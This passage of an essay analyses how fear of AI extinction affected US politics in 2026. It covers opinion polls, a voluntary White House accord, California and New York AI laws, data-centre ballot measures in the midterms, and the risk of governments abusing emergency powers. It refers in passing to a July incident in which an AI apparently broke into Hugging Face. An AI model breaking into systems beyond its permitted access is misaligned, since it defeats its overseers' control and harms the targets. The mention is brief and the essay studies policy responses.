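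"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees, then called for a slower pace. In September a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly resigned over the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay supporting a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should pace itself. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

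The public seems to have been receptive, though its views changed little. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be bad. The share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March, but with 1,277 respondents a three-point rise could easily be chance.

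The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports more detail from Politico's survey of 2,064 adults that month, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it would almost certainly do so. A pause to reduce the risks was favoured by 48%, while 31% wanted development to continue. At least 15% of those asked therefore saw a moderate risk or worse but did not favour a pause. YouGov had found more support for a pause in 2023, between 57% and 69% depending on the wording. But it asked about a six-month pause on only some kinds of AI, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that support had fallen.

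Americans also want things from AI policy that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down, though very few want to stop it completely, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that made people choose, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead first. Politicians could cite either poll as evidence that they are following public opinion.

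Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban developing superintelligence. The Blaze reports that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, instead signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as the companies agreeing to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

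Pressure from companies explains the accord better than pressure from voters did. Several of the firms had asked for a slower pace two weeks earlier, and the accord let them promise precautions without accepting a law. Voters probably contributed by making it awkward for the president to do nothing five weeks before an election. But most of them wanted more than they got, since a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The alarm of 2026 produced the same kind of remedy as in July 2023, when public concern was already high and seven companies made voluntary promises to President Biden, including outside testing of their systems.

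### State laws without a disaster

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York enacted a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

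Both governors signed before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused either law. Voters did not force the laws through either, although polls suggested that they approved. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that also polled well but that several large AI companies opposed. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and the 2025 law drew on their report. Anthropic endorsed the law before he signed it. California had the same governor and much the same public opinion both times, so expert advice and weaker company opposition probably mattered more than any change in voters' fear.

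The laws are also modest. A company that publishes a poor plan and follows it may still comply, and neither law stops the development of superintelligence. But if the companies had wanted to keep an incident like July's quiet, the laws might have made that harder.

### The November elections

Polling before and during the midterm elections on 3 November suggests that the incidents of 2026 did not make extinction a leading political concern. In June, The Argument found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list in October. *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. If each voter could name only one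 issue, about three in ten chose any other, including AI, health care and immigration.

Gallup asked again between 4 and 19 November. About 20% named inflation or the cost of living as the country's most important problem, and 16% named the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

None of these pollsters asked the same ranking question in both June and November, so they could have missed a rise of a few points in AI's priority, but AI clearly did not become a leading issue. In Pew Research Center's autumn survey, 54% of those who backed Democrats called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. AI may therefore matter more in Democratic primaries than in the country as a whole.

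AI was still a serious campaign issue because of data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over them helped Democrats win control of Congress, while well-funded groups that favour rapid AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states had long had Republican governors.

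Voters also acted directly. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, counts 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, 40 of which passed. Maine got a 180-day moratorium and Ohio an outright ban on construction. The count is slightly high because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

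The researchers had asked 1,000 adults about data centres in August, and 65% opposed building them in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI and the industry, and some of them may have had catastrophe in mind. A Quinnipiac poll had also found 65% opposed in March, before the break-in, which is another reason to doubt that fear of runaway AI was behind the vote.

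It is less certain that data centres decided any of these races. The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who already preferred a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, and the party out of power usually gains in midterm elections.

Bans on data centres could slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build in other states or abroad. Ohio voters have protected their water and their electricity bills, but they may not be much safer from a superintelligence trained elsewhere.

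### The danger of emergency powers

Some people worry mainly that fear will change policy too much. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, wrote in 2021 that governments facing a catastrophe tend to seize emergency powers and abuse them, which he called the "stomp reflex". In his view, citizens in a disaster usually behave better than the leaders who claim to be saving them from panic.

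The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many powers granted in an emergency outlast it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The fear that a Soviet attack would leave only minutes to respond helped to entrench a system in which the American president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

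AI could give governments similar excuses. A government that wanted to stop anyone from building a superintelligence would need to know who owned large numbers of advanced chips and what they were doing with them. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if technology ever let a single person destroy civilisation, preventing this might require surveillance of nearly everyone. He was not recommending such surveillance for today's conditions, but a government could use the same reasoning long before such technology existed. Some of the public might not object. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, people who expected the world to end soon were more willing to support extreme measures, including martial law.

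Campaigners can respond by asking for something specific and limited. The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, which gave neither government new power over its citizens. A law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents restricts only a handful of firms. By contrast, a demand to "do whatever it takes" lets the government decide what is necessary. Legislators can also give emergency powers an expiry date and let courts review how officials use them.

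This reply is persuasive for audits and incident reports, but harder to apply to an international halt, which somebody would have to verify. The 1987 missile treaty offers some encouragement. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They could check what left the factories, but had no authority over people in the surrounding towns. Inspectors could monitor the largest data centres in much the same way, because such buildings are hard to hide. If dangerous AI eventually runs on a few ordinary computers, inspecting large sites will no longer be enough, and Kemp's worry will be much harder to answer.

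### An event, a demand and someone able to meet it

When fear for survival has contributed to a change in policy, campaigners have usually been able to point to a vivid event and make a concrete demand of a body with the power to grant it. Some of these conditions matter more than others.

A vivid event seems to be the least necessary condition for policy change. Congress set its 2005 target for finding asteroids although no asteroid had killed anyone in living memory, and California passed its AI law before any AI had broken into another company. Vivid events also achieve little by themselves. *The Day After* drew 100 million viewers but changed few opinions, and the Hugging Face break-in did not bring AI close to the top of voters' concerns. The Chelyabinsk meteor came closer to changing policy, perhaps because NASA already had a programme that could take more funding.

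A concrete demand matters more than general support for action. In September 2026 a majority of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI down, but that goal didn't specify what legislators should vote for, and the AI companies were able to fill in the details themselves. People who disliked data centres could ask for a ban on building them, and they got binding laws in several states, even though their complaints were much smaller than human extinction.

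But Sanders's bill and the freeze were also concrete, and both failed because the people who could have granted them refused. A freeze needed the agreement of both Reagan and Moscow, which a vote in Massachusetts could not secure. Within three years of Gorbachev's coming to power, the two governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, although the mass protests had subsided by then. NASA could look for asteroids without another country's consent, and Ohio's voters could pass their ban themselves. Anyone who wants to stop the development of superintelligence must persuade Washington and probably Beijing, and each can cite the other as a reason to continue.

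Three dangers are too few to prove a rule, and some others fit it less well, but they make it doubtful that frightening more people would be enough to change policy. In 2023 two thirds of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons might end the human race, 20 points more than were concerned that AI might. Yet the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a protest like the one that drew a million people to Central Park in 1982.
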